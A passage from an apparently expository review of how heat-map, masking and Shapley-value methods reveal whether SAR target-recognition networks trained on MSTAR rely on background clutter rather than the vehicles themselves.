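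The choice of layer alone can move a heat map from the vehicle to the background. Li, Chen and colleagues used eight CAM methods to make heat maps for two T72 chips at five depths of VGG-16. At the two shallowest depths, Grad-CAM produced noisy maps with a bright background and a dim vehicle. They attribute this partly to Grad-CAM's use of one weight for a whole feature map, which suits early layers badly because the values there vary more from place to place. At the two deepest layers, every method except Grad-CAM located the vehicle fairly accurately. *A multi-weight self-matching visual explanation for cnns on sar images* (2025) reports similar results for a ResNet50. Of the six CAM methods it compares, the four designed for photographs gave diffuse maps, and in some images Grad-CAM highlighted the background. The paper attributes this to the way SAR forms images.

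If Grad-CAM tends to highlight grass whatever the network does, then Heiligers and Huizing may have found a flaw in the method rather than in their network. But both of these papers introduce a new CAM variant and count it as a success when a map covers the vehicle, which assumes that the network uses the vehicle. Lewis, Scarnati and Parke (2020), in *Investigating the saliency of SAR image chips*, also expect a well-trained network to focus on the object and ignore the background. Whether networks do this on MSTAR is disputed. If a network does use the grass, a method that always outlines the vehicle is wrong but scores higher than one that correctly highlights the grass. Bauer and colleagues therefore object to using localisation, the degree to which a map falls inside a chosen region, to test an attribution method.

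The ResNet50 case suggests that the flaw isn't always in Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM correctly shows which cells add to the score for the last layer of a standard ResNet, though not for that of VGG-16. If the maps came from that ResNet layer, the highlighted background cells did support the class, although the vehicle may have contributed to their values.

Li, Chen and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on where the vehicle is. They multiplied each chip by its heat map, which darkens whatever the map leaves out, and measured how far the network's confidence in the class fell. The average fall was 86.4% with Grad-CAM and 57.3% with CS-CAM, the best of the eight methods. So Grad-CAM did leave out more of what this network used. But confidence still fell by more than half with the CS-CAM maps, which lay mostly on the vehicle. Darkening the grass may have caused this, but multiplying by a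 heat map also dims parts of the vehicle and produces chips unlike any in the training data. The test can't separate these effects.

A few examples can mislead even if every map is right. Heiligers and Huizing's network relied on clutter for six of ten classes. If they had shown a map for only one class, chosen at random, there would have been a 40% chance that the class didn't have the problem. With two classes, the chance that neither had it would have been 4/10 × 3/9, or about 13%. Guo and colleagues' evidence comes from a single T72, and Li, Chen and colleagues base their conclusion about the vehicle on five chips, all of T72s.

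### Allowing for area

Heat maps are hard to judge by eye because the vehicle fills so little of the image. A vehicle 7 m long and 3 m wide covers 35 by 15 pixels at MSTAR's spacing of about 0.2 m. That is 525 of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 by 128 chip, or 3.2%. If the vehicle is 2.5 m high, its shadow at a depression angle of 15° takes up roughly another 4 to 10%, depending on which side faces the radar, and the rest is clutter. A uniform heat map would therefore have about 90% of its total on the clutter, so finding most of a map's total off the vehicle is not enough to show that the network favours clutter.

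Viewers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and overlook the clutter. For example, a map might have the value 1 on each of the 525 vehicle pixels and 0.1 on each of the other 15,859. The vehicle's values add up to 525 and the others to 1,586, so three quarters of the map's total lies outside the vehicle. With the usual colours, though, the map shows a red vehicle on a dark blue background, and most viewers would say that the network uses only the vehicle.

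A region's share of the map's total can be adjusted for area by dividing it by the region's share of the chip. A value of 1 would mean no preference. The vehicle in this example has 25% of the total on 3.2% of the area, which gives 7.8. But this ratio depends on the crop. If the same map covered only the central 64 by 64 pixels, the vehicle would have 60% of the total on 12.8% of the area, and the ratio would fall to 4.6. The average value on the vehicle would still be ten times the average outside it, so the ratio of the two averages is safer for comparing studies with different chip sizes.

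Clutter can still matter when its average attribution per pixel is low. Integrated gradients produces values that add up to the change in score from the reference image. If the map in the example came from this method, pixels outside the vehicle would account for three quarters of that change, however little each one contributed. A faint texture spread over a whole field would produce such a map. Totals are therefore needed to measure how much evidence a region provides, since averages show only where the evidence is concentrated. Grad-CAM's totals generally don't have this meaning.

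### Nine methods on six networks

In 2024, Bauer and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories made the broadest comparison of heat maps for SAR networks, using six networks trained on simulated chips from SAMPLE and tested on measured ones. Two of the researchers had earlier applied several saliency methods to SAR networks in Melzer, Severa and Vineyard's *Exploring SAR ATR with Neural Networks*. The smallest of the six networks, ShuffleNet, has about 350,000 parameters, and the largest, VGG16, has 134 million. Accuracy ranged from 87.3% for EfficientNet-B0 to 94.0% for VGG13. MnasNet, with 836,000 parameters, reached 89.5%, and VGG16 reached 93.8%.

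Three of their nine methods need no reference image: the plain gradient, input times gradient, and deconvolution, which runs feature maps backwards through the network to the pixels. Integrated gradients does need one, and so does DeepLIFT, which passes the difference between the chip and the reference back through the layers. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over several noisy references. The remaining three, occlusion, feature ablation and KernelSHAP, hide parts of the chip. Feature ablation differs from occlusion in that its patches, here 3 by 3 pixels, don't overlap. Bauer and colleagues left the software's settings at their defaults and scored the maps on 400 chips. (They describe the sample as 20 chips per class, which for SAMPLE's ten classes would make only 200.)

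They measured the quality of the maps in four ways. The most important measure is faithfulness, the agreement between a map and what actually changes the output. For many random sets of pixels *P*, it compares the sum of the map's values in *P* with the drop in the score when those pixels are hidden:

corr( Σ *aᵢ* over *i* in *P*, *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* with *P* hidden) ),

where *aᵢ* is the map's value at pixel *i*. Average sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the chip changes slightly. Sparseness is 0 for a uniform map and close to 1 for a map with a single bright pixel. Random logits compares the map for the correct class with the map for a randomly chosen class, and the two should differ.

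These scores don't rank the networks consistently. MnasNet's maps were among the less faithful with most methods, but with input times gradient they became much more faithful relative to the other networks' maps. Deconvolution gave faithful maps only for the two EfficientNets, while feature ablation appeared faithful for all six networks. Feature ablation has an advantage here because it builds its map by hiding pixels, and faithfulness is also measured by hiding pixels. The plain gradient scored low on faithfulness for every network and high on sparseness, so a high sparseness score doesn't show that a map is faithful. If a network uses the texture of a whole field, a correct map of it can't be sparse.

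To measure localisation, Bauer and colleagues made masks by removing noise from each chip and then picking out the target and the shadow. They calculated four measures for these two regions and none for the clutter. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random pixel inside the region has a higher value than a random pixel outside it. Normalized scanpath saliency rescales the map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and then averages it over the region. Relevance rank accuracy is the fraction of the map's *n* highest pixels that fall inside a region of *n* pixels. Information gain measures, in bits, how much better the map marks the region than random noise does.

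The table shows three of these measures for the earlier map, which is 1 on the vehicle and 0.1 elsewhere. The middle column gives the average result for a map of pure noise.

| Measure, for the vehicle | Pure noise | 1 on the vehicle, 0.1 elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the map's total | 3.2% | 25% |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Normalized scanpath saliency | 0 | 5.5 |
| Relevance rank accuracy | 3.2% | 100% |

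The map gets the best possible score for a region of this size on all three measures, although three quarters of its total value lies off the vehicle. The scores would be the same if every pixel off the vehicle had a value of 0.5. A high score means that the vehicle's pixels stand out from the rest, but it doesn't show how much the other pixels contribute in total.

On these measures, VGG16's maps lay clearly on the target. Its AUC for the target was almost perfect with nearly all the methods, though its normalized scanpath saliency was less impressive. All three measures were higher for the target than for the shadow. MnasNet's maps also favoured the target, but by a smaller margin. Information gain showed a similar pattern for all six networks. When Bauer and colleagues grouped the results by similarity, target and shadow scores formed separate clusters, except for MnasNet's shadow scores.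 Methods of the same family also clustered together, so agreement between two methods that hide patches, for example, is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods. The comparison with the shadow needs particular care because several of the methods use a black reference image and therefore cannot assign any importance to a black region.

Bauer and colleagues think it reasonable to conclude that VGG16 focuses more on the target than MnasNet does. They used the same nine methods and the same masks for both networks, which makes the comparison fairer than one between separate papers. But most methods produced less faithful maps for MnasNet than for VGG16. MnasNet may therefore use the vehicle just as much, and its blurred maps may not show this.

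The result also doesn't show whether Heiligers and Huizing or the Fraunhofer group is right. The networks in the Sandia study were trained on simulated chips and tested on measured ones, which have different clutter, so learning the simulated ground would have helped them little in the test. It would have helped more on MSTAR, where the same patch of grass appears in both the training and test chips.

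## What happens when the vehicle, the shadow or the clutter is hidden?

Hiding a whole region of a chip shows how many vehicles a network can still recognise without it, whereas heat maps only show how the network's score divides over the chip. Belloni and colleagues ran this test on MSTAR in a study published online in October 2020. They took AlexNet, a 2012 network already trained on photographs, replaced its last layer and trained it further on MSTAR, shifting the chips by random amounts in every round. With nothing hidden, it classified 98.17% of the test chips correctly.

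They then used the SARbake masks to black out the target region, the shadow and the clutter in every test chip, one or two at a time. They didn't retrain the network on these altered chips. The table gives the percentage of each vehicle's chips that the network still classified correctly.

| Vehicle | All visible | Target only | Shadow only | Clutter only | Target hidden | Shadow hidden | Clutter hidden |
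|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 | 97 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 97 | 4 |
| BMP2 | 96 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 29 | 60 | 11 |
| BRDM2 | 99 | 3 | 3 | 37 | 88 | 13 | 9 |
| BTR60 | 97 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 44 | 23 |
| BTR70 | 100 | 6 | 2 | 70 | 29 | 98 | 5 |
| D7 | 100 | 88 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 87 |
| T62 | 99 | 26 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 60 | 18 |
| T72 | 97 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94 | 17 |
| ZIL131 | 97 | 36 | 48 | 97 | 97 | 74 | 34 |
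| ZSU234 | 99 | 99 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 72 | 99 |
| **All** | **98** | **34** | **16** | **23** | **27** | **65** | **33** |

Hiding the target costs 71 percentage points, hiding the clutter 65 and hiding the shadow 33. Belloni and colleagues conclude that the network takes most of its information from the target and the clutter and uses the shadow least. (The shadow is already dark, so blackening it changes the chip less.)

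Results vary widely between vehicles, which the averages in the bottom row don't show. The network gets 23% right from the clutter alone, more than twice the 10% expected from guessing, but the ZIL131 and the BTR70 account for almost three quarters of that. Seven of the ten vehicles score below 10%.

### Four telling vehicles

The network recognises 99% of ZSU234 chips from the vehicle alone and 4% whenever the vehicle is hidden, so Belloni and colleagues conclude that it identifies the ZSU234 from the target area alone. But accuracy falls to 72% when only the shadow is hidden, even though it is 99% when both the shadow and the grass are blacked out. A black patch in the middle of visible grass seems to lower accuracy by itself.

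The pattern is reversed for the BTR70. The network scores 6% on the vehicle alone, 70% on the clutter alone and 98% on the two together. Belloni and colleagues attribute the high score to the matching background in MSTAR's training and test chips, which Schumacher and Schiller had described in 2005. This result is the best evidence in the table that the network learned to use the grass in the background. However, adding the real shadow to the clutter lowers the score from 70% to 29%.

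The results for the D7 bulldozer are harder to explain. With the vehicle hidden, the network recognises none of the D7 chips. With the grass hidden too, it recognises 80%. Belloni and colleagues take the 80% as a sign that the network uses the D7's shadow. But the same shadow is visible against its usual grass background when only the vehicle is hidden, and it doesn't help there. Perhaps the network tends to answer "D7" when a chip is mostly black. That would also account for the 87% and 88% in the other two columns with black clutter. But it can't fully explain the results, since the network still recognises 99% of the ZSU234 chips against the same black surroundings.

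Belloni and colleagues raise a similar suspicion about the ZIL131 truck, which scores 97% on complete chips, without the vehicle, and from the clutter alone. Either its patch of ground is unmistakable, or the network labels a chip "ZIL131" whenever it is uncertain, which would give the truck a high score even if the network couldn't recognise it. Distinguishing these explanations requires knowing how many of the other vehicles' chips the network also labelled ZIL131 when only the clutter was visible. It misclassified 77% of all chips in that test, but the table gives only the correct classifications. If the network has such a default, it depends on visible clutter, because the truck's score falls to between 34% and 48% when the clutter is black. The default also can't explain the BTR70's 70%, since every BTR70 chip labelled ZIL131 counts as an error.

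### Moving a black square over aligned vehicles

Masking whole regions doesn't show which part of a vehicle matters. To find out, Belloni and colleagues extended the sliding-window occlusion test from single images to groups of images, producing what they call a classification map. They rotated and shifted the MSTAR chips so that every vehicle was centred and faced right, then trained a network on them that reached 98.47% accuracy. Next, they placed a black square of 11 by 11 pixels, about 2.2 m wide on the ground, in the same corner of every chip in a group. The share of chips that the network still classified correctly became the map's value for the 5 by 5 pixels under the middle of the square. They moved the square by 5 pixels and repeated this until the map was full. Dark areas on the map are those where covering them lowered accuracy the most.

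With one group per vehicle type, the darkest area for the 2S1, BMP2, T72 and ZSU234 was the rear centre, usually the highest part of the vehicle and on tanks the turret. For the D7 it was the cabin and the front blade. The front end also mattered for the 2S1, BTR60, T62 and ZSU234. In the maps of the BRDM2 and BTR70, the vehicle was brighter than its surroundings, which means that a square on the grass or shadow hurt recognition more than one on the vehicle. These are two of the three vehicles that the other network recognised best from the clutter alone, so the two tests support each other, although both fill the hidden area with black.

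Belloni and colleagues also grouped the chips by the vehicle's orientation, in five ranges of 72 degrees. The critical area was mostly on the side facing the radar, and the high rear part of the vehicle was critical in all five groups. This makes physical sense, because surfaces facing the radar give the strongest returns. But we would also expect this result from a network that simply reacts to large changes in brightness. A black square changes the pixels of a bright turret far more than those of grass, so part of the turret's importance may come from the colour of the square.

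Two details of the method limit what can be concluded from the maps. The maps record only whether the answer stays correct, so a square that nearly changes the answer doesn't show up. Belloni and colleagues also outline the darkest parts with an automatic threshold, or with the lowest 10% of values if the threshold would include more than half of the map, so the outline always contains something, even when the map is almost uniform.

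Belloni and colleagues repeated all this with a network trained without the random shifts. On the aligned chips it reached 95.12%, about three points less than the network trained with them. Its critical areas were larger and blurrier and no longer centred on turrets or other specific parts. For the 2S1, BRDM2, BTR70 and ZIL131, it seemed to rely more on the background than on the vehicle. They conclude that training with shifted images makes a network both more accurate and easier to explain. But this training doesn't remove the shortcut, because a shift moves the vehicle and the surrounding grass together, so the grass still predicts the label. The network that recognised 70% of BTR70s from clutter alone had been trained with shifted images.

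### Scale models in a laboratory

The background repeats in MSTAR, so that dataset can't be used to test what the same method finds without the repetition. Belloni and colleagues had a second dataset that comes closer to allowing this test, the Military Ground Target Dataset, which they recorded at Cranfield University in Britain. It contains radar images of three model vehicles, a T64, a T72 and a BMP1, each about 1.5 m long, at a resolution of about 3 cm. There are 288 training and 288 test images of each model. Recordings from the same period, which share a laboratory background, are never split between the training and test sets. The turrets also point in different directions in the two sets.

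The network was less accurate on these images, reaching 92.47% with the extra training images and 78.53% without them. The extra images here included copies with simulated radar noise as well as shifted copies. The dataset has no region masks, so there are only classification maps and no equivalent of the table. In these maps, the sides mattered for the BMP1, the centre for the T64, and the front and back for the T72. The sides facing the radar were again critical, but the highest part of the vehicle often wasn't. Belloni and colleagues suggest that the model vehicles' round plastic turrets reflect less energy back to the radar than the metal turrets in MSTAR, or that the different depression angles contribute.

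The well-trained network's critical areas lay on the models, as they should when the background doesn't help identify the target. On aligned data, the network without the extra images was right only 67% of the time, and in one range of orientations it also used parts of the background. Belloni and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had picked up a chance correlation or multipath echoes from the model itself.

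### Missing information or an unfamiliar picture?

Several of the results above suggest that blackening a region distorts the image as well as removing information, so the accuracies in the table may not measure what each region contributes. The distortion also differs greatly between regions, since hiding the vehicle blackens only about 3% of a chip, while hiding the clutter blackens roughly 90%. The similar losses of 71 and 65 points therefore don't show that the vehicle and the clutter are about equally important.

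A very similar effect occurs with photographs. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blackened 16 by 16 pixel patches of ordinary photographs and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. Once a quarter of the image was black, the wrong predictions were mostly unrelated to the photograph. By the time half was black, the predictions had drifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The predictions also changed quickly when the least important patches were blackened first, which shows that the black patches themselves distorted them. Crossword puzzle is a plausible guess for an image full of black squares, and ZIL131 or D7 may be the corresponding guess for a damaged radar chip.

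Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, found the same drift in brain scans, where black patches pushed a network towards "healthy" while the tumour was still in view. They measure it by comparing how often the network gives each answer. If *pₖ* is the share of altered images that get the answer *k*, and *qₖ* the share of complete images that do, the bias is

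Σₖ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ* / *qₖ*).

The bias measure is 0 when the shares stay the same. With ten equally common vehicles and a network that calls every masked chip a ZIL131, it is ln 10, or about 2.3. Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias without retraining the network. They fit a linear correction to its class scores so that the answers for masked images match those for complete ones. For ten classes, the correction has only 110 adjustable numbers. They tested it on medical data, not on radar images, and it could mislead someone diagnosing a shortcut. If it were fitted on chips without vehicles, it would learn to recover the right class from any trace of the grass in the scores, and so would overstate how well the original network can identify the class from grass.

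The more common remedy is to train a new network on masked images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on complete photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the useful information remained, and most of the drop came from the unfamiliar input.

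The gap is just as striking on MSTAR. The AlexNet recognised 34% of the chips from the vehicle alone, whereas Shaya, who applied the same masking in training and testing, obtained 98.5% with a more modern network in 2026. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Shaya kept a 64 by 64 pixel square around the vehicle, nearly 13 m on a side, which includes a good deal of grass and shadow. But Heiligers and Huizing, who used segmentation masks and trained on segmented targets, had already reached 97.2% in 2018, so the vehicle's own returns are clearly enough to tell the ten types apart. The 34% came from one network tested with black surroundings that it had never seen in training, so it isn't evidence that the vehicle holds too little information or that the network needs this particular grass.

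A drawback of retraining, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, is that the retrained network is no longer the one whose decisions were in question. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise notes that masking without retraining measures a particular network, while retraining reveals more about which features of the dataset are informative. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that the results of retraining partly reflect the structure of the data, regardless of the quality of the network or the attribution method.

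The outline of the mask can cause trouble too. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, split up what a retrained network can learn about the class *C* from a masked image *x*′. With *M* for the mask and *I* for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another,

*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′).

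The first term on the right is what the remaining pixels reveal, and the second is what the mask's outline reveals. The last term is zero if one can read the mask off the image, as with a solid black hole in bright grass, and the second term then counts in full. SARbake's masks follow the vehicle's silhouette, so a network retrained on chips with the vehicle cut out could learn that a long hole means a ZIL131 and score well without using the grass. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) describes a choice, for real images, between leaked information and a mismatch between training and test data, and avoids both by training with masks that don't depend on the image or its class. Shaya's square is such a mask for MSTAR, since it has the same size and position in every chip.

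Belloni and colleagues didn't retrain their network on images with holes, so it couldn't learn what the holes meant. The holes' outlines could still have affected its output. A black, vehicle-shaped hole beside a dark shadow looks much like a larger shadow, and the network may have treated it as one.

### When one cue can stand in for another

Hiding a region makes it look more important than it is when the mask is unlike anything the network saw in training, and less important when another region provides the same evidence. For example, if a network's score is the larger of the evidence from the target and the evidence from the clutter, and both equal 1, hiding either one alone leaves the score at 1, so neither appears to matter.

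| Hidden | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | max(1, 1) = 1 | – |
| Target | max(0, 1) = 1 | 0 |
| Clutter | max(1, 0) = 1 | 0 |
| Both | max(0, 0) = 0 | 1 |

Hiding either cue alone doesn't change the score. Hiding both shows that the cues are redundant, because the score drops by more than the two single drops added together. If the network needed both cues, so that the score were min(*t*, *c*), hiding either cue or both would lower the score by 1, and the joint drop would be smaller than the sum of the two single drops.

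This is a good reason to test every combination, as Belloni and colleagues did with their three regions. With the shadow visible throughout, hiding the target lowers accuracy by 71 points, hiding the clutter by 65, and hiding both by 82, far less than the sum, 136. No vehicle in the table keeps its accuracy both when only the target is hidden and when only the clutter is hidden. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the network needs both regions to recognise most vehicles. But if a large black area is enough to disrupt the network, hiding the clutter will sharply lower accuracy even when the network could have recognised the vehicle from the target alone, and the test won't reveal the redundancy.

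The classification maps also miss redundancy inside a region, because they test only one small square at a time. Belloni and colleagues suggest this may be why the ZIL131 has no critical area. It is one of the longest vehicles in MSTAR, and if the network can identify it from either the cab or the rear, covering one leaves the other visible. Detecting this would require hiding two squares at once. The square has 576 positions on a 128 by 128 chip, so there would be 165,600 pairs to test for every image in the group. Retraining doesn't solve the problem either, since accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are removed, as Hooker and colleagues point out. They recommend removing progressively more of the image and watching for a sudden drop in accuracy.

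## What share of the decision do Shapley values give to each region?

A region's contribution depends on which other regions are visible. In the masking test by Belloni and colleagues, revealing the clutter raises accuracy by 65 points when the vehicle and its shadow are already visible, but by only 11 points when just the shadow is visible. Shapley values combine such differences into one number per region. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide a team's winnings among players who had contributed unequally. For a radar chip, the players are the target region, the shadow and the clutter, and the winnings are the network's score or its accuracy.

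### Dividing the credit

Start from an image with everything hidden and reveal the regions one after another. Each region earns the change in output that its arrival causes. This depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. If *v*(*R*) is the output when the set of regions *R* is visible, and there are *n* regions in all, region *i* gets

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*R*|! (*n* − |*R*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*R* with *i*) − *v*(*R*) ].

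The sum runs over every set *R* of regions that doesn't contain *i*, and |*R*| is the number of regions in *R*. The factorial fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the regions in *R* come before *i*. With three regions, it is 1/3 when *i* comes first or last, and 1/6 for each of the two regions that could come before *i* when *i* is second.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, list properties that make the Shapley rule attractive. The values add up to the difference between the output for the complete image and the output for the empty one. A region that never changes the output gets zero, and two regions with interchangeable effects get equal values. If the output is the sum of two functions, each region's value is the sum of its values for those functions. No other rule has all four properties.

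Shapley values also handle redundant cues better than hiding one region at a time. If either the target or the clutter is enough for a score of 1, whichever appears first raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets a Shapley value of 1/2.

Belloni and colleagues didn't calculate Shapley values, but their table contains seven of the eight accuracies needed. The calculation below uses their overall accuracies and assumes 10% for the eighth, a completely black chip. Each entry is the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, when that region is added.

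| Order of appearance | Target | Shadow | Clutter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target, shadow, clutter | 24 | −1 | 65 |
| Target, clutter, shadow | 24 | 33 | 31 |
| Shadow, target, clutter | 17 | 6 | 65 |
| Shadow, clutter, target | 71 | 6 | 11 |
| Clutter, target, shadow | 42 | 33 | 13 |
| Clutter, shadow, target | 71 | 4 | 13 |
| **Average** | **41.5** | **13.5** | **33.0** |

The averages add up to 88, the difference between 98% and the assumed 10%. The target gets 47% of that total, the clutter 38% and the shadow 15%.

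The assumption matters little. Completely black chips are identical, so the network assigns them all to the same class, which is correct about 10% of the time. If the true figure were 7%, each region's value would rise by one percentage point, and the differences between regions would stay the same.

The black fill is a bigger worry because, on average, 56 of the 88 points go to whichever region is added last and replaces the remaining black fill.

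The same calculation can be done for each vehicle separately. Assuming that the network labels black chips as neither "BTR70" nor "ZSU234", the clutter gets 75 points for the BTR70, the target 31 and the shadow −6. For the ZSU234, the target gets 92 points, the shadow 10 and the clutter −3.

### Credit that two regions earn together

Some information exists only in the relation between regions, such as how bright the vehicle is compared with the grass. *Interpreting Multivariate Shapley Interactions in DNNs* (2020) measures this kind of effect as the reward of a coalition minus the sum of what its members get individually. For two regions *i* and *j* out of three, this is the average of

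*v*(*R* with *i* and *j*) − *v*(*R* with *i*) − *v*(*R* with *j*) + *v*(*R*)

over two cases, one with the remaining region hidden and one with it visible. A positive result means that the two regions achieve more together than separately. Redundant regions give a negative result.

In Belloni and colleagues' figures, the expression for the target and the clutter is 65 − 34 − 23 + 10 = 18 with the shadow hidden and 98 − 33 − 27 + 16 = 54 with it visible. Their interaction is the average of the two, 36 points. The shadow's interaction is 16 points with the clutter and 11 with the target. All three interactions are positive, but large black areas that disrupt the network could also make them positive.

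### From regions to pixels

With three regions, each chip has only eight versions. If each of the 16,384 pixels in a 128 by 128 chip is a player, the number of versions has nearly 5,000 digits. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, a family of approximations for such cases.

KernelSHAP, the general-purpose member of the family, fits a linear model to the network's outputs for partly hidden copies, as LIME does, but with different weights. For *d* players, a copy with *m* of them visible has the weight

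(*d* − 1) / [ *C*(*d*, *m*) · *m* · (*d* − *m*) ],

where *C*(*d*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* players out of *d*. For a chip cut into 16 squares, a copy with one square visible, or one hidden, counts about 3,400 times as much as a copy with eight visible. The weight is infinite for the empty and the complete image, which forces the linear model to match the network exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee prove that with all possible copies the regression yields the exact Shapley values. In practice, KernelSHAP uses a sample. Deep SHAP is faster because it passes contributions back through the layers by DeepLIFT's rules, but it treats the inputs as independent and the network as linear.

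How an algorithm removes a pixel matters as much as how it approximates the sum. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) sorts 24 algorithms by these two choices. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using the network's expected output given the visible features. On MSTAR, this definition could give credit to clutter that the network ignores. Suppose a network uses only the vehicle's pixels, and every T72 stands on the same distinctive grass. The grass is then enough to predict that the network will answer "T72", so the expected output rises as soon as the grass is visible, and the grass gets half the credit. Sundararajan and Najmi give a numerical example with the function *y*². The variable *x* gets an attribution of 11.25, exactly as much as *y*, even though the function never uses *x*, because the two variables are correlated in the data.

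Their remedy is Baseline Shapley, which replaces hidden features with fixed fill values and runs the network on the result. Clutter then gets a value of zero if the network ignores it. The drawback is that the network is run on images that no radar would produce. KernelSHAP usually has a similar drawback. Sarpong and Commey point out that it fills in hidden features as if they were independent of the visible ones, although neighbouring pixels in a radar image are correlated.

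Adding up the Shapley values of the pixels in a mask doesn't give the region's own Shapley value either. In an extreme case, a network gives a score of 1 if every pixel is visible and 0 otherwise. If the two players are the vehicle and the rest of the image, each gets half of the score. If the players are individual pixels, each gets 1/16,384, so a vehicle of 525 pixels gets 3.2%.

In *IRASNet*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) used pixel-level SHAP to examine a network trained on simulated SAMPLE chips with added noise. The training method was supposed to make the network ignore differences between simulated and measured images, but the SHAP maps for measured chips showed that it still used the clutter. Such maps help locate the problem, but treating whole regions as players is a simpler way to calculate what percentage of the output the clutter accounts for.

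### Eight networks on MSTAR

Li and colleagues calculated each region's share of the decision in 2023, using Baseline Shapley with the target, the shadow and the clutter as the players. They used the score of the correct class before the softmax. Because a black fill would look like shadow, they replaced hidden regions with random noise, taking the absolute values of draws from the normal distribution N(0, 0.1). They averaged five repetitions and expressed each region's value as a percentage. The last two columns of the table come from a second experiment, in which they changed the brightness of the clutter in the training chips.

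| Network | Parameters (millions) | Target | Shadow | Clutter | Test accuracy | Clutter, brightness changed | Test accuracy, brightness changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 44.5% | 19.6% | 35.9% | 95.7% | 6.6% | 90.3% |
| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 53.2% | 19.7% | 27.1% | 97.2% | 11.2% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 40.8% | 28.2% | 31.0% | 92.8% | 24.2% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 38.2% | 28.6% | 33.3% | 93.1% | 23.9% | 83.1% |
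| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 33.0% | 32.8% | 34.2% | 95.8% | 22.5% | 90.8% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 34.5% | 26.1% | 39.4% | 95.8% | 36.9% | 86.5% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 36.5% | 25.7% | 37.8% | 98.0% | 36.3% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 27.4% | 23.0% | 49.7% | 98.2% | 45.3% | 95.2% |

In the four largest networks, the clutter has a larger Shapley share than the vehicle, though only slightly larger in MVGGNet and ResNet50. ConvNeXt-Tiny has both the highest MSTAR test accuracy and the highest clutter share, so choosing a network by accuracy would have selected the one that relies most on clutter.

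A-ConvNet's shares are close to those calculated above for Belloni and colleagues' AlexNet, but one set divides up accuracy and the other a class score, which weakens the confirmation. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) shows that even for a single model, the most important feature can change when Shapley values explain the yes-or-no decision instead of the probability or the log-odds.

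Li and colleagues also tracked the shares during training. In the A-ConvNet run they plot, the clutter's share rises early on, which they take to mean that the network first concentrates on background differences. But the curves differ between networks, and the only feature they all share is that clutter contributes something.

The interactions between regions grew during A-ConvNet's training. After training, the interaction between target and clutter was the largest of the three interactions in every network except MVGGNet. In A-ConvNet it was 4.5 points, while the three regions' Shapley values summed to 16 points.

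### Brightness or texture?

Li and colleagues trace the shortcut partly to the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR), which compares the mean brightness of the target region with that of the clutter:

SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean of target / mean of clutter).

Definitions vary, and Jang and colleagues use the brightest target pixel instead of the mean. A class average is useful as a shortcut only if it differs between classes and stays the same from training to test, and both conditions hold on MSTAR.

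| Vehicle | SCR in training (dB) | SCR in test (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| BTR70 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| BMP2 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| BRDM2 | 9.7 | 10.3 |
| BTR60 | 10.5 | 11.2 |
| 2S1 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| T72 | 11.5 | 12.0 |
| T62 | 13.8 | 14.5 |
| ZIL131 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| D7 | 16.6 | 17.3 |
| ZSU234 | 16.7 | 17.3 |

The averages span more than 7 dB, but none differs by more than 0.7 dB between training and test. On average, a BTR70 is about 2.9 times as bright as its surroundings, and a ZSU234 is about 6.9 times as bright.

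However, the SCR can't identify all ten vehicles. Matching each test average to the nearest training average identifies only four of the ten correctly, although the wrong answers are always neighbours in the table. The SCR can therefore narrow the choice to two or three vehicles, but the network needs other information to decide between them. The ratio also depends on the vehicle as well as the ground. A vehicle that reflects strongly has a high SCR on any given field, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether the vehicle is bright or the grass is dark.

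To test whether the SCR causes the reliance on clutter, Li and colleagues removed it as a cue. For each training chip they drew a new ratio SCR′ at random between 11 and 14 dB, whatever the vehicle, and multiplied every clutter pixel by

*α* = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20).

If the value drawn for a ZSU234 chip at 16.7 dB is 12 dB, *α* is about 1.7 and the grass gets brighter. With the same draw, a BTR70 chip at 9.3 dB gets *α* = 0.73, so its grass gets darker. The vehicle and shadow don't change. The clutter pixels keep their relative brightness, so the texture remains.

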